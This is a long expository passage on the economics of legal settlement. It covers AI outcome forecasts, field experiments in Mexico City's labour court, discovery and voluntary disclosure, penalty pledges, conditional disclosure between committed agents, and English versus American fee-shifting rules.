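More information improved predictions least in the cases that were hardest to predict, where litigants would most want help. The researchers compared their full model with a simpler one that used only basic facts, such as the court and the area of law. In the most predictable fifteenth of the documents, the two models' predictions differed 3% of the time, and the full model was right in 90% of those instances. In the least predictable fifteenth, their predictions differed 45% of the time, and the simpler model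 was right slightly more often.

The forecasts also didn't become more certain as the record grew. Among cases of the same length, average uncertainty hardly changes from the first filing to the last. Forecasts from documents filed late in a case are more uncertain overall, but only because the predictable cases have already ended by then. This fits poorly with the idea that the parties learn from litigation, though they may still learn from evidence that never reaches the court file.

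Because that evidence is missing, the data can't show why a case is hard. The law may be unclear, in which case both sides are equally uncertain and could settle. Or one side may hold a decisive document that is missing from the model's data, in which case the plaintiff faces the screening problem.

### Settlement at middling uncertainty

About a quarter of the most predictable documents came from cases that later settled. The share rose to more than half for documents with low to moderate uncertainty, then fell to about a third for the least predictable.

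The forecasting view explains the fall, since uncertain cases leave more room for the two sides to disagree, but not the low settlement rate in clear cases, which should be the easiest to settle. Lera and colleagues suggest that nobody really contests many clear cases. A defendant who is sure to lose may never respond, and a judge may quickly dismiss a hopeless claim. The Taiwanese debt collection suits fit this explanation, since many ended in default judgments and few settled.

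Part of the pattern follows from how uncertainty is measured, because settlement is one of the three outcomes the model forecasts. Its near-certain forecasts are mostly of a win or a loss, so if they are accurate, few of those cases will settle. A forecast with maximum uncertainty gives settlement a probability of one third, so if such forecasts are calibrated, about a third of those cases will settle. Settlement would therefore be less common at both extremes of uncertainty than in the middle, even if uncertainty had no effect on bargaining.

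The researchers propose a measure that leaves out settlement and compares the chances of winning and losing. A forecast of 60% settlement, 16% win and 24% loss would count as a close case. A forecast of 60% settlement, 2% win and 38% loss would count as clear, because the plaintiff would win only 5% of the time without a settlement.

### Language models and the Supreme Court

General-purpose language models can make legal forecasts without special training on court records. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued on the merits before the US Supreme Court in its October 2025 term.

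The usual accuracy scores made the models look better than they were. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's usual ideological alignments, not from analysis of the case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow and often technical grounds. All four models date from 2025 and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Better models would not fix the problem with the scores, because anyone who knows how the justices usually divide can predict many votes correctly.

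In the previous term, Stiglitz's specially trained model correctly predicted 82% of cases, against 76% for the leading human forecasting crowd, a difference of three or four cases. The crowd did better on individual votes, 80% against 74%.

### Who would buy a forecast

An accurate forecast can change bargaining only if someone obtains it. In *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, Gans (2024) asks which side would pay for one. In the model, a company sells a perfect forecast of the verdict, and a buyer can show it to the other side in a form that side can trust. Neither side has private information at first. If they settle, they split the savings equally.

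Suppose that in the running case a trial would cost the plaintiff 6 and the defendant 14, instead of 10 each. The bargaining range then runs from 34 to 54, so without a forecast the parties settle for 44.

Suppose the plaintiff buys the forecast and the defendant knows it. If the forecast is a win, the plaintiff shows it, the range becomes 94 to 114, and they settle for 104. If the forecast is a loss, the plaintiff hides it, but the defendant can guess why and refuses to pay. Going to trial would only lose the plaintiff 6, so the plaintiff drops the case and gains nothing by hiding the forecast. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the defendant buys the forecast.

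Whichever side buys the forecast, the plaintiff gets 104 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 41.6. The plaintiff would average 44 without a forecast, so it wouldn't want one even for free, while the defendant would pay up to 2.4 for it. The defendant's higher trial costs raise the settlement in every case when there is no forecast, but a forecast limits that increase to the cases the plaintiff would win. If trial costs were equal, the forecast would be worth nothing to either side.

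But the defendant doesn't buy it either. If the forecast costs 2, a defendant about to buy it expects to spend 43.6 in total, and the plaintiff expects to receive 41.6. Both would rather settle first, for 42.6. The forecast changes the settlement even though nobody buys it. Gans suggests that this is why companies would sell subscriptions instead of forecasts for single cases. A law firm that subscribes doesn't know which side of a future dispute it will be on.

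Parties with different priors have a reason to buy a forecast. In the earlier example, the plaintiff estimates a 70% chance of winning 100, the defendant estimates 45%, and a trial would cost each of them 10. Without a forecast they would go to trial, because the plaintiff expects to net 60 there and the defendant expects to lose only 55. With a perfect forecast, they would settle for either 100 or nothing. The plaintiff expects that payment to average 70 and the defendant expects it to average 45, so each expects to do 10 better than at trial and would pay up to that much for the forecast. They can't avoid the fee by settling before they see the forecast, because they still disagree about what it will be.

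Each side would prefer the other to pay, though. In Gans's solution, the two sides' trial costs differ enough that the seller can set a price only one of them will accept. The model leaves open what happens when costs are equal, and whether the two sides might buy the forecast together. A joint purchase would prevent either side from hiding the result.

Optimism also creates demand for forecasts among parties who would settle without one. Suppose that, on a claim worth 100, the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 55% and the defendant puts it at 40%, and they would settle for 47.5. The plaintiff expects a forecast to raise the settlement to 55 on average, and the defendant expects a drop to 40, so each would pay up to 7.5 for one, but they can't both be right. If the true chance is 40%, a plaintiff who buys the forecast loses 7.5 on average, plus the fee.

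Gans acknowledges that demand for an imperfect forecast would be lower and that the two sides' beliefs might not become common knowledge. A party's silence also reveals less when the other side doesn't know whether that party has a forecast. An earlier model of AI in settlement bargaining by Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett leaves out the decision to disclose.

### The Mexico City experiments

The best evidence from real disputes comes from Mexico City's labor court, which receives more than 35,000 cases a year and resolves fewer than 30,000. Nearly all come from dismissed workers who say their employers didn't pay the severance required by law. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) gave both sides in some of these cases a forecast of how their case would end.

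In the first phase of the study, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average. The employers' lawyers put the employers' chance at 68%, leaving the workers 32%. The average gap was 47 points, far above the threshold in the running case. The researchers' model put the workers' chance at 41%. Only 27% of the workers knew that the basic entitlement was 90 days' pay.

The researchers built the model from thousands of finished cases at the same court, using details from the original complaint such as the worker's wage, hours and time in the job. They printed each forecast on one sheet. In the first phase, the sheet showed the chance of each of five possible outcomes and the average amount the worker would collect under each. A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining it to whoever came to the hearing. The first phase included cases at any stage, and the second included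 cases at their first hearing. In both phases, the researchers chose at random who got the forecast.

| | Settled that day without a forecast | Increase with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, all cases | 6% | about 5 points |
| Second phase, all cases | 16% | 3.9 points |
| First phase, worker present | 19% | 15.5 points |
| Second phase, worker present | 27% | 14.1 points |

In the published version (2024), Sadka and colleagues describe this as nearly doubling settlement rates. That fits the first phase, but in the second the overall rate rose by only about a quarter, and the increase just missed the loosest usual standard of statistical significance.

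The forecast made almost no difference when the worker was absent, and workers came to only 18% of the hearings. Their lawyers were nearly always there and received the same forecast. If the lawyers had passed it on, more of the absent workers' cases should have settled in the following months. But after 42 months, the forecast still had no effect on those cases, while the effect among workers who had attended had shrunk only from 13 points to 11.

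Sadka and colleagues conclude that private lawyers often keep the forecast from their clients. The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, who typically charge about $100 to file a case and take 30% of what the worker collects. A worker who has just lost a job often can't afford to gamble on a judgment years away, but a lawyer with more than 30 open cases can. Workers chose whether to attend, so those who came may have differed from those who didn't. The result held when the researchers checked for this using hearing times, which the court assigned at random and which affected attendance.

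It is less clear how the forecast worked. A leaflet advertising the court's free conciliators had no effect, so having a research team in the building wasn't enough on its own. In a third phase, the researchers gave forecasts to dismissed workers who hadn't yet filed a case. Two months later, 39% of those without a forecast had settled, and the forecast raised the rate by about 6 points. The workers who saw it lowered their estimated chance of winning by only 6 points, from an average of 89%. A small change in belief may be enough when the two sides are already close to a deal. The parties didn't simply adopt the predicted sum, since only 29% of settlements in the forecast group fell within 25% of it, compared with 24% in the control group.

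The extra settlements mostly replaced judgments that would have left the worker with nothing. The average amount awarded, after fees and an allowance for delay, didn't change detectably. A measure that gives more weight to small sums showed a gain for workers who had attended. The typical worker therefore probably benefited, though a few may have given up a large award.

None of the three standard explanations of trial includes a lawyer who withholds a forecast from the client. In the simple models, a forecast given to one side's lawyer also reaches the client, but in Mexico City it usually didn't.

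### Other experiments

Niblett (2025), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, set out to measure how settlements change when the parties have a machine's prediction of the plaintiff's chance of success. Stiglitz cites the resulting manuscript, by Benjamin Chen and Niblett, as empirical evidence that predictions affect the beliefs that lead to settlement.

Another kind of algorithm predicts what each side would accept rather than what a court would decide. In an experiment that Hakimov (2026) registered under the title *Online Dispute Resolution*, pairs of people divide 100 points, and each person privately knows how many points they will get if the talks fail. In one version, both name the share they want. If the requests total 100 or less, the platform splits the remainder equally and recommends the result, which either side can refuse. If they total more than 100, the talks fail.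 A second version lets both sides revise their requests once.

A third version adds an algorithm that estimates each person's fallback from their request. Suppose the requests are 60 and 55, and the algorithm estimates fallbacks of 40 and 33. Those add up to 73, so the platform splits the remaining 27 equally and recommends 53.5 and 46.5.

People may ask for more if they expect the algorithm to produce an agreement anyway. *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?* (Gabuthy and Marchand, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment with an earlier automated system, in which the settlement rule encouraged aggressive bids. The new experiment, which ran in June 2026 with a planned 3,200 participants, found no significant difference between bids with and without the algorithm. The team therefore added a version that corrects the bids more strongly. Even if bids are similar, the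 algorithm may not produce more agreements, because participants can still refuse its recommendation.

Lawyers may also be slow to use forecasts. For *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave American public defenders software that predicts sentences. They call the experiment a failure in some regards and expect change to come to law more slowly than many people think.

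### Cheaper litigation

If AI also makes trials cheaper, as Thompson expects, the lower cost will discourage settlement while the forecasts encourage it. Suppose a forecast moves the plaintiff's estimate from 70% to 60% and the defendant's from 45% to 48%. With trial costs of 10 a side, they can now settle, because the gap of 12 points is below the threshold of 20. But if AI has also cut the cost of a trial to 4 a side, the threshold is only 8 points and they still go to court.

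Cheaper trials have a larger effect in the screening example. When each side's costs fall to 4, the plaintiff's best demand rises from 50 to 56, and the share of cases that go to trial rises from 50% to 80%. Average trial spending per dispute nevertheless falls, from 10 (50% of cases at 20 each) to 6.4 (80% at 8 each). A higher trial rate therefore does not always mean that disputes have become more wasteful for the parties, though it might be a problem for a court with a backlog.

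Lower costs also make more claims worth bringing. A plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning 100 loses 5 on average by going to trial at a cost of 10, but gains 1 at a cost of 4. A plaintiff with a stronger but smaller claim, such as a 40% chance of winning 20, loses 2 on average at the old cost and gains 4 at the new one. Cheaper trials therefore add weak cases to the court's workload, but they also let plaintiffs with small claims seek a remedy that used to be too expensive.

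### Unequal access to forecasts

Many people need cheaper legal help. Alexander's *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* cites a 2017 American study in which 71% of low-income households had needed help with a civil legal problem in the previous year. They received inadequate help, or none, for 86% of those problems.

But the people who most need forecasts may not get them. David Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach argued in 2021 that prediction tools shift information and costs between litigants, and Lera and colleagues think repeat players are best placed to use them. Forecasts are most accurate in clear cases, and in much routine litigation in American state courts, a company that files many claims sues an individual who has no lawyer. Prediction could therefore add to the stronger side's advantage.

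A forecast that only one side has can also cause trials that would not otherwise happen. Suppose both sides in the running case know only that the plaintiff's chance of winning lies between 20% and 60%. Both estimate 40%, and they settle. Then the defendant, an insurer, builds a model from its own past claims that gives it the exact chance. The plaintiff knows about the model but can't check its output. The situation is now the same as in the screening example, where half the cases go to trial.

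In Gans's model, this harm does not arise when only one side buys a forecast, because the buyer can prove what the forecast is. An insurer using a private model cannot offer that proof. Giving both sides the same tool would avoid the problem, or the forecast could come from a neutral source, such as the research team in Mexico City.

### Novel claims

Stiglitz worries that accurate forecasts could stop the law from developing. A claim that could change the law usually looks weak under existing precedents, so a model trained on those precedents will predict a loss. Suppose a plaintiff has a novel claim for 100, believes it has a 30% chance of winning, and would spend 10 on a trial. The plaintiff expects to gain 30 − 10 = 20 and sues. If a forecast lowers the estimated chance to 5%, the plaintiff expects to lose 5 and drops the claim. One such claim in twenty would have won, and its precedent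 might have helped many other people. If courts stopped ruling on a type of dispute, forecasts would also become outdated, because they would reflect how judges used to think.

The danger seems smaller where the law is openly unsettled, because forecasts are least informative in hard cases, so uncertain disputes would still reach court. Some plaintiffs also want a precedent more than money and would refuse a settlement whatever the forecast. The claims most at risk are those that look hopeless under current law and belong to people who would gain little from changing it. Stiglitz points out that courts can make themselves less predictable, for instance by choosing when to announce which judges will hear a case. But that would also make it harder for ordinary litigants to settle.

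### Whether better forecasts would end trials

Even imperfect forecasts can reduce trials caused by private information, as well as those caused by conflicting estimates. In the screening example, suppose the plaintiff learns from a forecast based on similar past cases which half of the 20% to 60% range a case falls in. The plaintiff then does best by demanding 30 from defendants in the lower half and 50 from those in the upper half. Every defendant pays, and the trial rate falls from 50% to zero.

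This works because each half is 20 points wide and the two sides' trial costs add up to 20. If trials cost 4 a side, the forecast would have to place each case within a range 8 points wide. Forecasts can prevent trials only if they improve at least as fast as AI makes litigation cheaper. The evidence suggests that this will be difficult with court records alone, since adding more information from the record did not improve forecasts of the least predictable disputes.

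A forecast also can't remove a party's reasons for wanting a trial. The insurer that gains a reputation worth 25 by fighting will refuse any settlement above 25, even if both sides know the plaintiff's chance of winning is exactly 40%. In Mexico City, where the forecast had its largest effect, about two-thirds of the first-phase cases in which the worker was present still didn't settle that day.

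Better forecasts would therefore probably make trials rarer, provided that both sides receive them and trial costs don't fall faster than the forecasts improve. They would be unlikely to eliminate trials, because a forecast close to Gans's perfect one would need the evidence that the court will see, including anything one side is withholding. Somebody would have to make that side hand it over, and much of a trial's expense comes from gathering and checking evidence.

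## Whether forced disclosure brings settlement

American courts make litigants hand over evidence before trial, a process called discovery. Whether this produces more settlements depends on what the two sides would have shown each other anyway and how they react to evidence that one of them wanted to hide.

### What discovery can compel

*An Economic Model of Legal Discovery* (Cooter and Rubinfeld, 1994) describes the main tools for forcing disclosure. Each side can send written questions to the other, question its witnesses under oath, demand documents and inspect physical evidence. A court can punish a party that doesn't answer fully and candidly.

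In the early 1990s a party could ask for anything relevant to the subject of the dispute, unless answering would be unduly burdensome. Since 2015 a narrower federal rule has required the material to be relevant to a claim or defence and the request to be proportional to the needs of the case. Some material is exempt from disclosure, such as confidential advice from a lawyer.

In 1989 Judge William Schwarzer proposed making both sides hand over all important documents at the start of every case, without waiting for a request. The later federal rule requires some early disclosure, but parties must still request most material. In a debate with a federal judge, the trial lawyer Michael Lynn objects to expanding early disclosure because he thinks lawyers would imagine the worst case the other side could bring instead of the one it will probably bring (Lynn and Hurwitz, in *Point Counterpoint Rethinking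 Mandatory Disclosure*).

### Why silence can reveal weakness

Courts wouldn't need to compel disclosure if litigants volunteered all their evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained in 1981 how voluntary disclosure could happen. If one carmaker advertises fifty miles to the gallon and its rival doesn't mention mileage, buyers will assume the rival's car does worse.

Suppose three kinds of defendant are equally common in the running case. A careful defendant has a 20% chance of losing, an average one 40% and a careless one 60%. Each has a maintenance log that proves which kind it is, and can show the log for free but can't forge it. The two sides split the savings from avoiding a trial equally, so they settle for the judgment the plaintiff expects.

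If nobody shows a log, the plaintiff expects a judgment of 40. A careful defendant can do better by showing its log and settling for 20. The plaintiff then knows that any silent defendant is average or careless, and expects 50. An average defendant now does better by showing its log too and settling for 40. Only careless defendants still have a reason to stay silent, so the plaintiff takes silence as proof of carelessness and settles for 60. Every case settles, and forcing the careless defendants to produce their logs would change nothing.

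Economists call this process unraveling. In Shavell's 1989 model of lawsuits, it leads every case to settle when all plaintiffs can prove their losses.

### Where unraveling stops

The plaintiff can take silence as proof of carelessness only if it knows that the defendant has a log. Suppose half the defendants of each kind never kept one. After the careful and average defendants with logs have shown them, the silent group contains all the careless defendants and half of the others, and their average chance of losing is 45%. A careful defendant without a log then faces a demand of at least 45, and refuses it because a trial would cost only 30. Cooter and Rubinfeld add that a plaintiff can't infer anything from silence about a kind of evidence it has never thought of.

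A party with several pieces of evidence may also show only the best. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models someone who publicly commits to one test, but can then secretly run more and report only the helpful results. If the audience is unsure enough about how many extra tests the person could run, and selective reporting could benefit the person, they do worse than if they could promise to stop after the first test. A defendant who may have hired five experts has the same trouble using one favourable report to persuade a plaintiff.

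Disclosure may also cost too much. If lawyers charge 12 to review the log before releasing it, a careful defendant would spend 20 + 12 = 32 to settle, compared with 30 to go to trial. An average defendant would spend 52 instead of 50. Neither shows the log, because the review costs 12 and settling saves only 10 in trial costs. Sobel (1989), in *An Analysis of Discovery Rules*, finds that if the plaintiff makes the final demand, as in the screening example, a defendant never volunteers evidence that costs anything to disclose.

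### Disclosure that exposes a weakness

Evidence can help an opponent do more than estimate the verdict. For example, a defendant's documents may contain trade secrets, or show the plaintiff's lawyer which witness to attack at trial.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) illustrate the problem with a war model adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country B is either strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. Country A thinks B is probably weak and makes one final offer. A strong B expects a net 50 from war and a weak B expects 10, so A offers 10. If B is strong, it rejects the offer and fights.

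B could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also learn which of two places B has left undefended. A surprise attack would gain A 8 at the undefended place and lose it 12 at the other, so A won't attack on a guess. Once A knows which place is undefended, it will attack and B will lose 15. Even if A offered 60 after seeing proof of B's strength, B would end up with 60 − 15 = 45, less than it expects from a war. A strong B therefore refuses the inspection and fights.

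*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers a related situation, in which an opponent who learned everything would leave the informed side with the least it would accept. Full disclosure is only one of many possible outcomes in that situation. In some of the others, the informed side does worse than if it had no evidence to show, presumably because the opponent can draw unfavorable conclusions from its silence.

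### What compulsion adds

In the screening example, where half the cases go to trial, the plaintiff nets 35 on average and the defendant spends 45. If a court made the defendant reveal its true chance, the plaintiff would demand 10 more than the expected judgment. Every defendant would pay, and the average payment would be 50. The plaintiff would gain 15, of which 5 would come from the defendant and 10 from avoided trial costs.

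Sobel found the same pattern in a model where both sides have private information. Forcing the defendant to disclose information makes trials rarer, helps plaintiffs and hurts defendants. Some cases still go to trial because the plaintiff has private information about its injuries. Sobel warned that most of the results depend strongly on the details of the model.

Forced disclosure can even help plaintiffs who can't prove their losses. In Shavell's model, the plaintiffs who stay silent include both these and others whose losses are small. If those with small losses are forced to reveal them, only the plaintiffs without proof remain silent. The defendant then has reason to offer them more, as Daughety explains, and fewer of them go to trial.

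Cooter and Rubinfeld, who start from conflicting forecasts of the trial outcome, reach a less favourable conclusion about forced disclosure. Each side volunteers evidence that will make the other less optimistic about trial, because this improves the settlement terms it can get, and hides evidence that would make the other more optimistic. Discovery therefore increases settlements when it organises this voluntary exchange, but increases trials when it forces out hidden evidence.

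Suppose the plaintiff in the running case puts its chance of winning at 35%, and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 45%. They can settle for any amount from 25 to 55. Discovery then turns up an embarrassing memo. The plaintiff's estimate rises to 70%, but the defendant, who already knew about the memo, thinks a jury will ignore it and stays at 45%. The plaintiff now wants at least 60 and the defendant will pay at most 55, so they go to trial.

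The memo causes a trial only because the two sides disagree about what it proves. Suppose instead that before disclosure the defendant privately estimated 70% because of the memo, while the plaintiff estimated 40%. Splitting the difference between 30 and 80, they would have settled for 55. After disclosure both estimate 70%, and they settle for 70. Discovery changes the terms here, but the case settles either way. If the memo is as damaging as both now think, the new terms are closer to what a court would award. Cooter and Rubinfeld expect evidence new to both sides to encourage settlement, because it brings the two forecasts closer together.

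Discovery is unlikely to save money just by moving the search for evidence earlier. The parties pay for discovery in every case that reaches it, but they would pay to bring out the same facts at trial only in the few cases that are tried. If one case in ten goes to trial, the parties break even only if finding a fact in discovery costs about a tenth as much as finding it at trial. Questioning a witness in a lawyer's office is cheaper than doing it in court, but Cooter and Rubinfeld doubt that it is 90% cheaper, so any saving has to come from preventing trials.

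### Requests that impose costs

The side that makes a discovery request pays to prepare it, and the other side pays most of the cost of answering. Suppose a request costs the plaintiff 1 to write and the defendant 15 to answer, and the plaintiff expects the answer to add 3 to the value of the claim. The plaintiff expects to gain 2 by sending it, although the two sides together spend 16 on evidence worth 3.

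A request can also work as a threat. A defendant facing a worthless claim would pay up to 15 to avoid answering if it believed the plaintiff would spend 1 on a request that would turn up nothing useful. Under the ordinary rules, the request is cheap enough to make the threat plausible.

Cooter and Rubinfeld would deter both uses by making the requesting side pay the reasonable cost of the answer. The plaintiff would then have to spend 16 to gain 3. But shifting the whole cost would hurt plaintiffs whose opponents hold most of the evidence, and a side with higher costs settles on worse terms. They therefore propose that the answering side pay costs up to a fixed amount and the requesting side pay the rest.

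### Evidence from the courts

Discovery's effect on settlement is hard to test because the federal rules give discovery to all litigants, which leaves no comparison group. William Glaser surveyed lawyers in federal cases for his 1968 book, *Pretrial Discovery and the Adversary System*. Cooter and Rubinfeld read the survey as confirming that discovery can make a trial more likely in some cases, but they note that Glaser didn't formally test any hypothesis.

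The evidence is better for motions, from which the parties can also learn how strong their cases are. In a 2013 study of federal court dockets, Christina Boyd and David Hoffman found that cases settled sooner after one side filed a motion, and that granted motions affected the timing more than denied ones. This is evidence about when cases settle, which may differ from whether they settle. Litigants also choose when to file, and may file when a case is already close to ending.

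The comparison with Taiwan doesn't establish that discovery causes settlement either, because other differences might also explain Taiwan's low settlement rate. The argument that discovery leads to settlement therefore rests mostly on theory, which is clearest when one side has evidence that both would interpret the same way.

### Pledging a penalty

Lavie and Tabbach proposed letting a litigant promise to pay a penalty if it loses at trial. A defendant who expects to win risks little by making this promise, so the promise signals confidence even if the defendant can't prove its case is strong.

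*Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (Guerra, Lavie and Turrini, 2025) tested this online with 2,041 people in the UK. In the scenario, a seller has sold a buyer a defective phone. The seller knows whether the defect is worth 50 or 150 points, while the buyer knows only that 150 is twice as likely as 50. The seller makes one offer. If the buyer refuses, each side pays 30 points for a trial, and the court awards the buyer the defect's true value. In some groups, the seller could pledge to pay the defect's value to a research fund, on top of the award, if the case went to trial.

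Suppose a seller who owes 50 offers 20, which is what the buyer would net from a trial. A seller who owes 150 could bluff by also offering 20, or honestly offer 120. If a refused bluff costs the seller 180, the buyer can accept at most 37.5% of offers of 20 without making bluffing profitable. With a pledge, a refused bluff costs 150 + 150 + 30 = 330, so the buyer can accept up to about 68% of them.

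Every participant played against a computer program. In the groups where people played sellers, 32% of those who owed 50 made the pledge, compared with 24% of those who owed 150. When pledges were available, the trial rate fell from 54% to 45% for sellers who owed 50, and from 30% to 26% for those who owed 150. But the program playing the buyer accepted offers at the rates the theory prescribes, so it was designed to accept low offers more often when they came with a pledge. These results show that people will use the pledge, but not that human buyers would believe it.

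Other participants played buyers against a program that made the offers the theory predicts.

| | Accepted when no pledge was available | Accepted when pledges were available |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of 20 (always with a pledge if available) | 14% | 19% |
| Offer of 120 (never with a pledge) | 92% | 86% |

The pledge made low offers more credible, though buyers still accepted far fewer of them than the 68% the theory predicted. It also made buyers suspicious of generous offers made without a pledge, even though they could not get more than 120 at trial. Guerra and colleagues call this "signaling by omission". Because offers of 120 were twice as common, the figures imply that trials became slightly more frequent overall, rising from about 34% to 36%. The stakes were small (participants earned £1.62 on average), but the result suggests that a new way to signal confidence can also make people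 too suspicious of those who don't use it.

### Disclosure on conditions

A pledge signals that a case is strong without revealing why. A party could instead reveal its evidence only to an opponent who is already bound not to exploit it. American courts can provide a limited form of this protection by ordering a party to use the trade secrets it obtains only for the lawsuit.

DiGiovanni and Clifton study a general version for computer agents that can read each other's commitments. Each agent submits a device, a binding rule that takes the other agents' devices as input. The device determines which of the others the agent reveals its private information to, and what the agent then does.

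In the war example, B's device admits inspectors only if A's device rules out the surprise attack and accepts a fair division. If A's device does both, B reveals its strength and they divide the territory. B gets 60 and A gets 40 if B is strong, while B gets 20 and A gets 80 if B is weak. Each side gets 10 more than it would from a war, and the undefended place stays safe. If A submits any other device, B reveals nothing and fights.

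Their theorem shows that some set of such devices can sustain an outcome in equilibrium if and only if the outcome meets two conditions. First, it must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan, possibly a random one, would produce it. Second, each agent, knowing only its own information, must expect to do at least as well as it could if the others joined forces to punish it while keeping their own information secret from it.

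The proof gives every agent a device that checks whether all the others have submitted the agreed devices. If they have, everyone reveals their information and carries out the plan. If one agent deviates, the rest share information with each other but not with the deviator, and punish it. The deviator can't gain, because the second test guarantees that the plan is at least as good for it as the punishment.

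Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for agents that can make conditional commitments but can't prove their private information. Her theorem also requires that no agent could gain by pretending to have different information. In the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, this incentive requirement and the right to walk away together prevent efficient trade. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the incentive requirement because their agents reveal information in a form that nobody can fake.

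Besides verifiable information, the theorem assumes that the agents start with the same prior, can read each other's commitment devices, and are bound by their own. They also need a shared source of random numbers for plans that involve chance. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had enough transparency or power to commit.

The devices in the proof are also fragile, because they cooperate only with the exact devices they expect. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that simulates the other agents' programs and cooperates if they would disclose and cooperate too. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability ε of cooperating without further simulation. An agent can exploit this by cheating, but it gains at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff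 when ε is 1%.

An agent still has to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and showing the code may give away the private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private information in a separate module from the code being shown, or having copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. They leave open how to build such programs from neural networks, and whether agents from different developers could understand each other's commitments.

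The theorem also doesn't determine which outcome occurs. If B is strong, any share for B between 50 and 70 is better for both countries than war. Suppose B's device accepts only a division that gives B 65, and A's device accepts only one that gives B 55. Each device treats the other as a deviator and carries out its punishment, so the countries fight over a difference of 10 in a war that leaves them 20 worse off in total. To prevent this, developers would have to agree in advance on how their agents divide the gains, or build agents that can accept more than one division.

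## Who pays the costs: fee-shifting and offer-of-settlement rules

Forecasts and disclosure affect settlement by changing what the parties believe. A court can also affect it by changing what they pay if they don't settle. The running case has so far used the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. Most Western legal systems make the loser pay at least part of the winner's costs (Katz 1998, *Indemnity of Legal Fees*), but no country applies the English rule in its pure form (Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno 2016, *Optimal Fee-Shifting Rules*).

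### The trial condition under each rule

Under the English rule, the plaintiff in the running case gains 100 after a win and loses 20 after a defeat, an average gain of 40 − 12 = 28. The defendant pays 120 if the plaintiff wins and nothing otherwise, an average of 48. The bargaining range therefore runs from 28 to 48, which is as wide as under the American rule but 2 lower. If the plaintiff had a 70% chance of winning, the range would run from 64 to 84, which is 4 higher than under the American rule. The English rule thus raises settlements for strong claims and lowers them for weak ones.

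The rule also matters when the two sides disagree about the odds. Using the earlier notation, and assuming that settling is free, the plaintiff will accept no less than Pp × J − (1 − Pp) × C, and the defendant will pay no more than Pd × (J + C). They go to trial when the first sum is larger than the second, which happens when

Pp − Pd > C / (J + C)

Under the American rule, the right side is C / J, the total costs divided by the stakes. With stakes of 100 and total costs of 20, a trial requires a disagreement of more than 20 percentage points. Under the English rule, it requires more than only 16.7 points, because the verdict determines who pays the costs as well as the damages.

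Suppose the plaintiff estimates a 63% chance of winning and the defendant estimates 45%. Under the American rule, they can settle for anything from 53 to 55. Under the English rule, the plaintiff wants at least 55.6 and the defendant will pay at most 54, so they go to court. If both sides were certain of winning, they would not settle under the English rule however high the costs were, since neither would expect to pay anything.

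The private information view leads to a similar result. In the screening example, a defendant's expected loss at trial now runs from 24 to 72 instead of 30 to 70. The plaintiff's best demand rises from 50 to 52, and the share of cases that go to trial rises from 50% to about 58%. The additional defendants who refuse the demand have weaker cases than those who refused before, so plaintiffs win 31.7% of trials instead of 30%.

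This effect depends on what the private information is about. If only the plaintiff knows the size of its losses, but both sides agree on its chance of winning, they also agree on who will probably pay the costs. The English rule then leaves the trial rate unchanged, as Reinganum and Wilde showed in their signaling model.

The effect can also disappear when both sides have private information. Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno (2015), in *Fee-shifting with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, study a model in which each side has its own evidence and both submit settlement bids at the same time. If neither side is much better informed than the other, each adjusts its bid to the rule, which changes the settlement amounts but not the settlement rate.

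### Why the English rule might reduce trials

These calculations hold legal spending fixed, but the English rule gives both sides reasons to spend more. Under the American rule, the plaintiff in the running case gains by spending another 1 on lawyers if this raises the chance of winning by more than 1 percentage point. Under the English rule, the plaintiff gains if the chance rises by more than half a point, because a win is worth 120 more than a defeat and the plaintiff has a 40% chance of recovering the extra 1. The defendant has a 60% chance of recovering any extra spending of its own, so it gains if its chance of winning rises by more than a third of a point.

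Higher costs make settlement more attractive. If total costs rose from 20 to 25, the English rule's threshold would be 25/125, or 20 points, the same as under the American rule with costs of 20. Real increases may be at least that large. Fenn, Grembi and Rickman, in *'No Win, No Fee', Cost-Shifting and the Costs of Civil Litigation*, found that costs in British employers' liability claims rose by about 25% after a reform in 2000 let claimants shift additional costs onto losing defendants. Katz estimated in 1987 that moving from the American to the English rule would raise spending per case by about 125%. An increase of that size would bring total costs in the running case to 45, and the parties could settle despite a disagreement of up to 31 points.

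John Hause simulated both effects in 1989 and concluded that the higher costs would outweigh the effect of optimism, so more cases would settle. John Donohue repeated the simulation with figures he considered more realistic and found that trials would increase.

Risk aversion also favours settlement. The difference between winning and losing is 100 for each side under the American rule and 120 under the English rule, so a risk-averse party will give up more to avoid a trial under the English rule.

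The English rule also leads plaintiffs to drop some weak claims. With a 15% chance of winning 100, going to trial is worth 15 − 10 = 5 under the American rule and 15 − 17 = −2 under the English rule. But it makes some small, strong claims worth bringing. A 60% chance of winning 15 is worth −1 under the American rule and 1 under the English rule. The number of trials therefore depends on which claims people bring as well as on how they bargain, and Katz concludes that theory can't settle the question.

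### Florida's experiment

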